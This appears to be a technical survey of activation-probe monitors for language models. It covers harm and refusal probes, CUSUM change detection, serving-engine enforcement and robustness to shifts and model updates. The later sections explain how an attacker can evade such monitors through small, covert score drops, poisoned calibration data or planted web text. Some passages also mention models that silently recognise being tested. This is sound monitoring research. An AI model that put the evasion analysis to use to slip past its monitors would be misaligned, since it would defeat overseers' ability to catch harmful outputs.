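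In OpenAI's internal monitoring, activation probes come before a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people responding at the end.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

The Iris Cyber Probe offers the best evidence so far on whether a probe benefits from memory. Reflection AI built the probe, which has about 350,000 parameters, for its 501-billion-parameter language model, Beam. For each token, the probe takes the activation at one middle layer, compresses it to 64 features, updates a memory of 128 numbers and outputs a harm score.

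Alfano and colleagues trained it on 52,387 conversations between users and AI agents, many of them generated by an automated attacker. A language model split each conversation into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. It then answered a series of policy questions to label each chunk as harmful or harmless. If different answers to an uncertain question led to different labels, the chunk stayed unlabelled. The training set had just over a million labelled chunks.

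The test set had 6,282 conversations with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. The researchers set each monitor's thresholds so that at most 5% of benign conversations in a separate validation set triggered an alarm.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations detected | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
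| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 reading the text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

Memory helped a lot with locating harm but only a little with detecting that a conversation contained harm somewhere. Part of the ten-point gap between the Iris probe and the probe without memory comes from the Iris probe flagging more harmless chunks. But the Iris probe also scored higher (0.884 against 0.835) on a measure that covers all false-positive rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With thresholds set to flag 1% of benign conversations, it detected 65% of harmful chunks, while the probe without memory detected 50%. All these figures measure agreement with labels written by a language model, which may have missed some harm.

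The comparison doesn't show how well a simple running sum would work. The researchers tried averaging scores over four tokens, but both the Iris probe and the memoryless probe did best on the validation data with no averaging. They didn't test longer windows or run CUSUM on the memoryless probe's scores, which would be the most useful comparison for a refusal detector.

A learned memory also needs a lot of data. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the recurrent probe did about as well as the one without memory, and it did better only with more. Yin and colleagues trained their refusal probe on 256 examples, so at that scale a fixed rule such as CUSUM, which has only a few settings to choose, seems the better option.

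#### Labels for chunks or for whole conversations

Alfano and colleagues also trained pairs of identical recurrent probes, one with a label for each chunk and the other with a single label for the whole conversation. Both used a version of Anthropic's weighting. In the best pair, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 for locating harmful requests and 0.86 for locating harmful assistance, on the same scale, where chance is 0.5. The probe trained on conversation labels scored 0.64 and 0.61. It was slightly better at detecting harmful conversations as a whole, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.947 for the probe trained on chunk labels.

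This matters for refusal because the easiest label to collect is whether the final answer complied. The weighting lets a probe learn from such labels, but these results suggest the probe would predict the outcome much better than it would locate the point where refusal was lost. These conversations were long, so the gap might be smaller for short reasoning traces.

#### False alarms and recorded attacks

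On SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions with AI agents, the Iris probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign sessions, some as long as a million tokens. The probe without memory flagged 0.65% and the attention probe 1.62%. Three language models that judged each session as a whole flagged from 0% to 0.09%, though false alarms are easier to avoid when judging whole sessions than when checking every token.

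At the same thresholds, the share of benign conversations that the probe flagged varied widely by data source. It flagged 2.5% of those from the automated attacker, 6.9% of those from deployment and 19.3% (standard error 8.6 points) of those from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. Adding deployment and vendor conversations to training data from the automated attacker raised the probe's score for locating harm in deployment and vendor data from 0.70 to 0.84.

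The Iris probe's advantage over language models disappeared on single requests without a long conversation. On 1,000 harmful and 750 benign cybersecurity prompts, all three language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

To see whether the probe catches attacks that get past Beam's own safeguards, Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks from Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts (8.27%). The probe flagged 1,171 of these attacks before the answer began and another 24 during the answer, which would have cut the success rate to 0.56%. It missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so the test does not cover attacks adapted to evade it.

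The false-alarm rates suggest what a live refusal detector would have to achieve. If 5.4% of benign conversations trigger an alarm and a typical one has 19,000 tokens, the average run length is about 340,000 tokens, compared with 100 in Itkin's tests. By the classical formula, CUSUM would need a threshold of up to 12.7 nats to match the Iris probe. The delay would then be about 25 steps in the running example, and much longer if the scores are strongly correlated.

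### When the alarms come

None of these studies measured detection delay in tokens from a labelled onset. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the response, even if most of the harmful content had already appeared. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate. The Gemini probes classify a finished prompt, so detection delay doesn't apply to them.

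Alfano and colleagues came closest by comparing the first alarm with the first harmful chunk in 2,828 harmful conversations:

| First alarm | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| Within it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| No alarm | 168 | 6% |

More than a quarter of the alarms were at least one chunk late. An alarm within the right chunk may also be late, since the test set has roughly 2,000 tokens per labelled chunk, counting unlabelled text. The early alarms could be false alarms or real warnings. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% in benign ones. When the researchers looked at the flagged chunks in harmful conversations, many seemed to contain harm that the labels had missed.

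In one example, a user presented destroying a company's billing data as routine offboarding. The first message, which asked only for an inventory of what to wipe, raised no alarm. The Iris probe flagged the later request to overwrite the database, then the assistant's reasoning about how to carry it out, and then the command itself. Kimi K3 scored both the request and the response below its thresholds.

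The probe has separate thresholds for requests and for the model's own text. Its score is supposed to drop when the model refuses, whereas a drop in a refusal signal suggests that the model is moving away from refusal. The two could complement each other. A harm probe could establish that a request is harmful, which a change detector on the refusal signal can't do, and the refusal signal might reveal the change earlier. For example, s1.1-7B gave no harmful help in the sentences where it began to imagine a student researching extremism. A monitor for harmful content might not flag those sentences, while a refusal signal might already be falling. Nobody has compared the two kinds of signal on the same traces.

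### Stopping a model in mid-generation

An alarm is useful only if the serving engine, the software that runs the model, can act on it. A serving engine processes many users' requests in batches, so at each step one large table of activations contains rows from many requests, and their order changes from step to step. *Undercurrent* describes a library that matches each row to its request and token, then sends it to the right probe. Each request gets its own copy of the probe, and its activations arrive in order. A running sum requires both, because scores from another user's request would corrupt it.

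The library can run a probe in two ways:

- An inline probe runs as part of generation. The engine waits for its verdict, so the probe can stop the request.
- An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation. Activations wait in a queue, which holds 32 entries by default, and the model doesn't slow down.

CUSUM adds almost no computation to a linear probe, so it could run inline. Running it asynchronously would be riskier because, by default, the library discards the oldest activation when the queue is full. If it discarded half the activations, the sum would accumulate evidence half as fast per token, and the detection delay would double. The developer can set the library to keep every activation, but generation then slows to the probe's pace.

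How soon generation stops depends on the engine. With Hugging Face Transformers, a library popular in research, an inline probe can stop the request before the next token. vLLM, an engine designed for heavy traffic, schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model generates at least one more token, and perhaps a few under heavy load. If the probe runs in a different process from the model, its result can arrive another step late.

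An extra token or two of delay matters little when detection already takes ten or twenty tokens, but it could matter at a refusal cliff, which occurs within a few tokens of the answer. One solution is to hold back the output until the probe has scored it, as Alfano and colleagues did in their speed tests. The model may still generate an extra token, but the user doesn't see it.

Developers also need to decide what happens if the probe fails. Undercurrent lets them set a time limit, for example 250 milliseconds, after which the request either continues unchecked or stops. In vLLM, waiting for one slow probe holds up every request in the batch. After five failures in a row, Undercurrent stops enforcing the time limit and logs a warning, so a broken probe doesn't use up the full limit at every token.

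Scoring every token slows generation slightly. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics processors with up to 64 simultaneous users. With 64 users and the probe sharing one of the processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe reduced the loss to 0.6%, but that figure understates the total overhead because it leaves out the 25% increase in hardware. The probe's arithmetic is negligible for a model of this size, so most of the overhead probably comes from moving activations and waiting for scores.

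### Monitors that translate activations into text

A probe can detect only the property its developers trained it to detect. Anthropic is also working on tools that describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A better reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so.

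Activation monitors could matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Anthropic's production monitors already rely on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says these aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

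The descriptions may be untrue or hard to read, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth or readability. A change detector also needs a score, so another model would have to judge how strongly each description suggests refusal. Because a full language model writes every description, producing one for each token would take far more compute than running a linear probe. The method seems better suited to examining the few tokens around a CUSUM alarm, where a description might help show whether the model had dropped a justified refusal or had correctly identified the request as harmless.

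## When the normal signal differs between tasks and over time

To detect a fall in refusal scores, a monitor needs a baseline, meaning the scores to expect when nothing is wrong. In the running example, the increment 1.5 − x is based on a refusal logit that averages 2 until erosion lowers it to 1. But the normal average may differ between tasks, or between early and late parts of a trace. It can also change when a service receives a different mix of requests or when the developer updates the model. If the baseline is fixed, this variation, which statisticians call nonstationarity, can cause false alarms or hide real erosion.

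### What a wrong baseline does to CUSUM

Suppose the logit averages 1.4 throughout a harmless task, such as explaining a security flaw. The increment then averages +0.1 instead of −0.5, so the sum drifts upwards even though the logit's average hasn't changed. With a threshold of 6.9, CUSUM raises a false alarm after about 41 steps on average, and does so on more than 99% of 200-step traces.

Smaller errors matter too. The table uses Siegmund's approximation, the same threshold and a standard deviation of 1. In every row, erosion lowers the logit by 1.

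| Normal average | Average steps to a false alarm | Average steps to detect erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.2 million | 41 |
| 2.0 | 6,400 | 14 |
| 1.8 | 670 | 11 |
| 1.6 | 120 | 8 |
| 1.4 | 41 | 7 |

If the logit's normal average is 0.2 below the assumed value of 2, false alarms become nearly ten times as frequent. A higher average makes false alarms rarer but erosion harder to detect. For example, if the logit normally averages 3, erosion lowers it only to 2, and CUSUM will probably miss the change.

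Raising the threshold is a poor solution. The threshold would have to be about 104 for CUSUM to average 1,000 steps before a false alarm on the task with a logit of 1.4. Detecting a drop in the logit from 2 to 1 on other tasks would then take about 210 steps.

### Variation between tasks

Nobody seems to have published how much the normal refusal signal varies between tasks, but related signals vary a lot. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the projection of the model's activations onto this direction stayed in its usual range when the topic was coding or writing. It fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although nobody was attempting a jailbreak. A detector with a baseline from coding sessions would probably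 raise false alarms on many therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

The projection depended mainly on the latest user message, which predicted the projection's level well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but not its change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Subtracting the normal level for each topic could therefore remove harmless variation, but it might also remove real evidence of risk, because low projections correlated moderately with harmful answers on the next turn.

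A score can even reverse its meaning between tasks, and moving the baseline can't fix that. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one probe for whether a model recognises an evaluation, applied just before the reasoning began, had an AUROC of 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark but did worse than chance on ordinary chat requests.

Differences between datasets also caused trouble for the Gemini probes on long prompts, and probably for one of the probes in the alarm-policy test.

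### Variation within a trace

The refusal score can change with position even when the model goes on to refuse. In R1-Llama-8B, it drops at the first token on both harmful and harmless prompts. If the logit averaged 1 over the first 20 tokens of every trace and 2 after that, the fixed CUSUM would raise a false alarm on most traces within those 20 tokens.

Averages at each token position can also mislead because short traces drop out of the later ones. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe predicted from unfinished reasoning whether the answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens and declined later. Only 566 of 1,500 traces, mostly on hard questions, were still running at token 512, and the paper attributes the decline to this change in the sample.

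The same could happen with refusal scores. For example, half of the traces might have an average logit of 2 and end at step 200, while the others average 1.4 and run to step 1,000. The overall average would then drop from 1.7 to 1.4 after step 200, even though the scores had not fallen in any trace. A baseline built from these averages would be wrong for both groups in the first 200 steps.

The effect of position can also depend on the task. In the evaluation-awareness study, several probes fell to near chance late in the reasoning on two benchmarks but reached an AUROC of about 0.70 at that stage on a third. A single correction for position would not suit all three benchmarks.

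Context can change what a direction represents. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a direction that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers replayed a conversation about AI consciousness to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. True and false answers to questions about that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, then swapped sides along the direction. Answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were, so a check using only generic questions would have missed the change.

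The reversal occurred even though Lampinen and colleagues had trained the direction to work both with and without an instruction to give opposite answers. They didn't test refusal directions or reasoning traces. But if a refusal direction reversed in the same way, the score could fall even though the model would still refuse.

### Changes in traffic

A threshold calibrated on one mix of requests may fail on another. In the running example, a threshold of 8.0 limits false alarms to about 1% of 200-step traces with a normal logit of 2. If a tenth of the traffic switches to the task with a normal logit of 1.4, the overall false-alarm rate rises to about 11%, because nearly every trace on that task raises an alarm.

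*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured this effect on a stream of prompts. A text classifier gave each prompt one score, so a step here is a prompt rather than a token. The main detector compared a window of recent scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

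The detector raised an alarm after the shift, and none on a matching unshifted stream, in 86.8% of 800 runs across four classifiers and five kinds of shift. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The changes were probably larger than a typical change in users, because most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were benign.

For the harder test, Leong combined 3,768 prompts, all benign, from five sources, including ordinary chat, code and creative writing. The KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after recalibration on the mixed traffic. The test excluded benign prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. A live service can't remove these in advance, so its false-alarm rate could rise even more.

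The results for CUSUM conflict. In one run on mixed traffic, its false-alarm rate approached 100%. In another run of nominally the same experiment, the rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong does not reconcile the two runs and makes no claim about CUSUM's robustness.

The first run's failure fits Leong's description of a calibration problem caused by more extreme scores in the mixture. CUSUM's abrupt response to a shifted average may also have contributed. In the running example, the sum drifts up instead of down once the average shifts by more than half a standard deviation, so small differences in how the two runs scaled or mixed the scores could have had a large effect. Neither explanation has experimental support yet.

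CUSUM performed much better in a simulation with a stable baseline. When 12% of prompts came from the shifted group, it detected every shift, after an average of 88 steps, while the KS detector caught 55%, after 1,421 steps. CUSUM could also detect a shift when only 4% of prompts came from that group, after about 930 steps. These scores came from an idealised distribution, and they show that CUSUM can benefit from adding up weak evidence when the baseline is right.

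### Model updates

An update can change a model's activations while the probe stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open chat models, updated the models, and tested the unchanged probes again. The updates were mainly quantization and LoRA fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model takes fewer resources to run. LoRA fine-tuning teaches a model new behaviour by training a small set of extra weights, which the developer can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA applies this fine-tuning to a quantized model.

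The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quantization to 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
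| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning damaged probes far more often than quantization did. Merging the extra weights made almost no difference, which suggests that the damage comes from the learned changes rather than from how the system runs them.

Refusal probes degraded least often, with AUROC falling by at least 0.05 in 7.9% of cases, compared with 35.9% for harmfulness probes and 57.1% for probes that detect personal information. But the refusal probes were trained to separate unsafe prompts from similar safe ones, so their labels don't indicate whether the model refused. They also read only the last token of the prompt. In a small additional test, the AUROC of probes that read the response fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt, so probes applied to a reasoning trace may be more fragile than the main results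 suggest.

The baseline can also shift while the AUROC stays the same. If an update lowered every logit by 0.6, the AUROC would not change, because it depends only on how the scores rank. But the normal average would fall from 2 to 1.4, and CUSUM would raise false alarms on nearly all long traces. A developer should therefore measure the normal scores again even after quantization.

Damaged probes are often repairable. Retraining them on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 cases. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 damaged probes, with a repair defined as recovering at least half of the lost AUROC.

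This method could hide an update that weakens refusal generally, because a map that makes the new activations resemble the old ones might restore high refusal scores without making the model refuse more often. Comparing the repaired scores with the updated model's actual answers would reveal this.

### Was there a refusal to lose?

Ordinary requests cause a more basic problem than small baseline errors. If someone asks for a cake recipe, the refusal logit may be around −3 throughout. The increment is then about 4.5 per step, and CUSUM raises an alarm at the second step. More accurate measurements of refused requests won't prevent this, because a low score is evidence of a loss only if there was some reason to expect a refusal.

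One option is to start CUSUM only when the early refusal scores are high, for example when the first ten logits average more than 1.5. The cake recipe would almost never meet this condition. If the scores are independent, about 94% of traces with a normal average of 2 would meet it, as would about 38% of those with a normal average of 1.4. The rule therefore removes false alarms on traces like the cake recipe but keeps many of those on traces whose normal average is just below the threshold.

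Selecting traces by their early scores also biases those scores upwards. Among the harmless traces that pass selection and have a true average of 1.4, the first ten logits average about 1.72, because traces with early scores that are high by chance are more likely to pass. Later scores then fall back towards 1.4 without any erosion. If the same ten scores were the baseline, this would look like a drop of about 0.3, so the baseline should come from different scores.

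The rule might also let through harmless requests that start with a high refusal score, like the question about killing a Python process. But it would exclude models that lean towards compliance from the start, such as s1.1-7B, and disguised requests that look harmless at first.

If a separate check flags harmful requests, the system can act on those whose refusal score starts low without waiting for the score to change. It then needs CUSUM only for flagged requests whose score starts high.

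### Baselines from the same trace or prompt

A monitor can avoid fixed assumptions about each task by taking the baseline from the current trace. If m is the average of the first few logits, the increment becomes

z = m − 0.5 − x

This works for any normal level, but m is a noisy estimate. With 20 independent scores, its standard error is 0.22. If m is too high by that amount, the average run length falls from 6,400 steps to about 530. With 100 scores, overestimating m by one standard error still reduces the run length to about 2,000. Correlation between scores makes the estimate less accurate. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9 that fades with distance, the average of 100 scores is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

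Leong found a similar problem with a betting test that had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. In simulations, the actual rate was at most 0.8% when the test used the true normal average, but it reached 4.5% when the test estimated that average from 500 scores and 2.2% when it used 2,000. A single reasoning trace usually can't provide that many scores before the refusal signal could start to erode.

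This method fails when the signal erodes early. If the logit falls from 2 to 1 before the baseline period begins, m is about 1 and there is no further drop to detect. If it falls halfway through that period, m is about 1.5 and the later increments average zero, so CUSUM can eventually reach its threshold only through random fluctuation.

Scores from the prompt avoid this problem because they come before the trace. But the score may shift suddenly when reasoning starts, even in a healthy trace. Chrabąszcz and colleagues saw a clear drop in their harmfulness score at this boundary when the final answer was safe. A refusal detector that took its baseline from the system prompt, as the entropy detector does, would face the same difficulty, since instructions and reasoning are different kinds of text. A prompt baseline therefore needs a correction for the usual shift, estimated from other traces.

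A rolling baseline keeps updating during the trace. Leong recommends one for long streams of prompts in which benign traffic gradually changes, but within a reasoning trace it could hide a slow decline in the refusal signal. If the logit falls by 0.01 per step, the average of the previous 50 scores stays only about 0.25 above the current one. The increment then averages about −0.25, and CUSUM may never detect the decline, however far the logit falls.

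### Baselines for each task or position

Nonstationarity is not a problem in itself if the developer knows the normal pattern. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a generalised CUSUM in which the distributions can differ at every step. If the normal average at step t is μ(t) and erosion lowers it by 1, the increment is

z = μ(t) − 0.5 − x

Its average is again −0.5 before erosion and +0.5 afterwards. The false-alarm bound and the delay are the same as with a constant baseline.

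The drawback is that μ(t) must be learned for every kind of task. If each of ten tasks needs its own 299 safe traces to certify a 1% false-alarm rate, the total is 2,990. The monitor must also identify the task correctly, because mistaking a task with a logit of 1.4 for one with a logit of 2 brings back the original problem.

Adapting a monitor to a new kind of data can help a lot, even without retraining the probe. Chrabąszcz and colleagues kept their probes fixed and retrained only the small classifier that uses the shape of the score curve. On the Aegis safety dataset, this raised the AUROC in all seven models, from a range of 0.31–0.88 to 0.85–0.93. The adapted classifiers did 2 to 11 percentage points worse on the original dataset than classifiers trained for it, so one adapted version may not work well on both datasets.

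Another option is to subtract the score of a matched reference, such as an earlier version of the model reading the same trace. This removes variation that affects both models equally, but the reference adds its own noise. If the two noises are equally large and independent, the information rate in the example halves to 0.25 nats and the delay doubles to 28 steps. If they are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, the difference is only as noisy as the original score, so the delay stays at 14 steps. Running a second model on every trace takes a lot of compute, and the subtraction would hide erosion that affects both models.

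### Designing for the worst case

A developer can choose one detector that works for a range of normal averages instead of estimating the average for each task. In *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009) showed that, under certain conditions, the best rule for the worst case is an ordinary CUSUM designed for the least favourable pair of distributions, which are the normal and changed distributions that are hardest to tell apart.

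In the running example, suppose the normal average is at least 1.4 and the average after erosion is at most 1. The least favourable pair has averages of 1.4 and 1, which gives the increment

z = 0.4 × (1.2 − x)

A threshold of 6.9 now guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 steps for every normal average in the range. But when erosion lowers the average to 1, each score adds only 0.08 nats of evidence, so the delay is about 86 steps instead of 14. The delay is this long even for a trace that starts at 2, because the rule has to allow for normal scores near 1.4. If the normal range extended down to 1, it would overlap with erosion, and no rule based on these scores could separate the two.

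The original theory assumes that the distribution of scores is constant both before and after the change. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to scores whose distribution keeps varying after the change. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) treats distributions that are unknown and vary over time both before and after the change. This case is closer to a reasoning trace, but the theory still needs limits on how far normal scores can vary.

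### Gradual and fading erosion

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, studied changes that develop over time. They assumed independent scores with a known, constant distribution before the change. Let g(n) be the average evidence that the first n scores after the change provide in total. To first order, the shortest possible worst-case delay is the n for which

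g(n) = ln γ

where γ is the required average run length. For a sudden, permanent drop, g(n) is n × D and the formula gives Lorden's bound.

If the average logit starts at 2 and declines by 0.01 per step, g(n) reaches 6.9 after about 74 steps. The fixed CUSUM takes 87 steps, so knowing the decline exactly reduces the delay by only about 13 steps. The reduction could be larger for a different decline.

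As with dependent scores, CUSUM's simple recursion no longer works, and the most likely starting point of the change can move backwards when a new score arrives. Liang and colleagues therefore search only a recent window of scores, as Lai did. They proved that this doesn't affect the first-order delay if the window is at least as long as the delay.

A drop in the refusal signal may be impossible to detect in time if the signal recovers. Suppose the logit drops by 1 and then recovers, so that after n steps it is 1/√n below normal. Accumulating 6.9 nats of evidence then takes more than half a million steps. If the gap instead shrinks like 1/n^(1/4), it takes about 58 steps. A temporary drop may be harmless if the model ends up refusing, but not if the reasoning has already committed the model to complying.

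For cases where the developer doesn't know how far the scores will fall, *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) proposes estimating the new distribution from a window of recent scores. With a window of ten scores, the first-order delay in the running example rises from 14 steps to about 20. This method lets CUSUM handle erosion of unknown size, but it doesn't correct a wrong baseline. On the harmless task with a logit of 1.4, it would estimate a drop of 0.6 from the assumed normal level.

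A detector might also be designed to ignore gradual changes that are too small to matter. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) tests whether a changing average differs from the average over an earlier period by more than a chosen amount. For refusal, resampled answers could help set that amount by showing how far the score can fall before the model starts to comply.

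## Attackers who know how the detector works

An attacker can choose how the scores change, and may know that the monitor runs CUSUM on a refusal signal and how strict its false-alarm limit is. This doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, which covers only safe traces. A threshold that flags 1% of safe traces will keep flagging 1% as long as ordinary traffic resembles the calibration set.

An attacker can undermine that guarantee only by influencing the ordinary traffic. With 299 safe traces, the minimum for certifying a 1% rate, the threshold is the highest peak in the calibration set. One attack mislabeled as safe in that set could raise the threshold for everyone and hide real erosion. Text planted on web pages could also trigger alarms for legitimate users whose agents read it.

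The guarantee on delay is more fragile. Lorden's bound, ln(γ)/D, assumes a fixed information rate D as the required average run length γ grows. An attacker who makes the drop smaller also makes D smaller, and the theorem sets no lower limit on D.

### How small changes escape CUSUM

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an attacker who knows γ and chooses the size of the change accordingly. The monitor watches a continuous noisy signal whose average rate of change shifts by δ. For a CUSUM with threshold h, two formulas are exact:

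average run length = (2/δ²) × (e^h − h − 1)

average delay = (2/δ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1)

Setting the first formula equal to γ gives h, and the second then gives the delay. The table applies the formulas to the running example, where refusal logits have a standard deviation of 1, with γ = 1,000 and one score per unit of time.

| Drop in the average logit | Average delay in steps | Drop × delay |
|---|---|---|
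| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 111 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 243 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 431 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 819 | 8 |

When the drop is about 1/√γ, or 0.03 here, the delay is 56% of γ. For smaller drops, the delay approaches γ itself, so the alarm comes about as late as a false alarm would. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert if the delay grows in proportion to γ rather than log γ.

They measure damage as the size of the change times the delay, shown in the last column of the table. Damage peaks at a drop of about 0.1, and the peak grows in proportion to √γ. Raising γ from 1,000 to 100,000 lets a covert attacker do ten times as much damage, although the delay for a drop of 1 less than doubles. Strict limits on false alarms therefore do little harm when failures are ordinary, but they greatly help an attacker who adapts to them. Keeping γ secret wouldn't help much, because any drop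 between 0.05 and 0.2 does nearly 90% of the maximum damage.

A reasoning trace gives separate scores, not a continuous signal. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, proved similar results for this case. What matters is γ × D, the evidence that would build up over one average run length:

- If γD grows without limit, the delay is about ln(γD)/D.
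- If γD approaches a positive constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ.
- If γD approaches zero, the delay is about γ.

This version holds when the divergence between the two distributions is nearly the same in both directions, as it is for small shifts of a Gaussian. The theorem also assumes independent scores, a known and constant pre-change distribution, and an attacker who picks one new distribution and keeps to it. As γ grows, the new distribution must approach the pre-change one, and the sum's overshoot past its boundaries must vanish. Ramtin and colleagues proved that the overshoot vanishes for Gaussian and exponential distributions.

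The theory assumes that the monitor's CUSUM uses the correct likelihood ratio for whatever drop the attacker chose, which favors the monitor. A CUSUM designed for a drop of 1 would take about 440 steps to detect a drop of 0.1, compared with 243 for one designed for that drop. CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure when both distributions are known, so no other rule could shorten the theory's worst-case delays.

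### When does a small drop do harm?

The discrete-time paper uses a more general measure of damage:

damage = delay × D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1

For a shift in a normal distribution, D is proportional to the square of the drop, so with ρ = 1/2 the damage is again the drop times the delay. The largest possible damage grows like γ^(1−ρ), and the attacker achieves it by keeping γD roughly constant. If ρ were 1, the damage would be about ln(γD), which increases with the size of the drop, so hiding would no longer help the attacker. Hiding therefore helps only if the harm per step shrinks more slowly than the evidence per step.

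That condition is plausible for someone who floods a network with slightly too much traffic, since every extra packet adds to the load. Refusal works more like a switch. When Yang, Meier and colleagues steered R1-Llama-8B away from refusal but left its original reasoning in place, the model still refused more than half of the requests. A drop of 0.1 in the average logit would probably not change the outcome for most requests. If compliance requires a drop of at least 0.5, D can't fall below 0.125 nats in the example. Lorden's bound then applies again, and the delay is at most about 31 steps for a CUSUM designed for that drop.

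A model that is almost equally likely to refuse or comply may need only a slight push to comply. A more serious problem is that the theorems concern changes in the monitored score, which may not match changes in the model. The model's inclination to refuse could collapse while the probe's score hardly moves. An information rate measured on ordinary failures is therefore a poor guide to the rate under attack.

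Harm also needn't build up step by step. An attacker may want only one set of weapon instructions, and then only has to get them before the alarm. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) analysed hidden radio transmissions this way in *LPD Communication*. A transmission succeeds if it probably ends before the listener's detector raises an alarm, so the sender chooses both its power and its duration. For refusal, the equivalent measure is the share of harmful traces that reach an answer without an alarm. This share can be high even when the average detection delay is short, if the refusal signal is lost just before the answer.

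### Designing for the weakest drop that matters

A minimax robust CUSUM, designed for the least favourable pair of distributions, needs a limit on what the attacker can do. Unnikrishnan and colleagues assume that the normal and changed distributions each belong to a known class. The CUSUM increment must be at least as likely to exceed any given value under the least favourable normal distribution as under any other normal one, and no more likely to exceed it under the least favourable changed distribution than under any other changed one. Their theorem also requires independent scores and some technical conditions.

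The drawback is a slower response to large drops. In one set of simulations, the normal distribution was known and the attacker could choose any shift between 0.1 and 3 standard deviations. The table gives the delays in steps, at an average run length of 1,000.

| Actual shift | CUSUM designed for that shift | Robust CUSUM, designed for 0.1 | Generalized likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243 | 243 | 496 |
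| 0.4 | 43 | 56 | 57 |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 12.4 |

The robust rule takes twice as long to detect a shift of 1, and the slowdown grows with the average run length. At an average run length of 20,000 steps, or false alarms on about 1% of 200-step traces, the robust rule would need nearly 50 steps, compared with about 16 for the rule designed for a shift of 1. The generalized likelihood ratio is better if large drops are more likely, but its worst-case delay is twice as long.

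The method works only if the class excludes arbitrarily small drops, so it doesn't defeat a covert attacker. A minimum drop of 0.1 is safe only if the model keeps refusing after smaller drops. Nobody has published a safe minimum for a refusal probe, and finding one would require experiments that include attacks on the probe.

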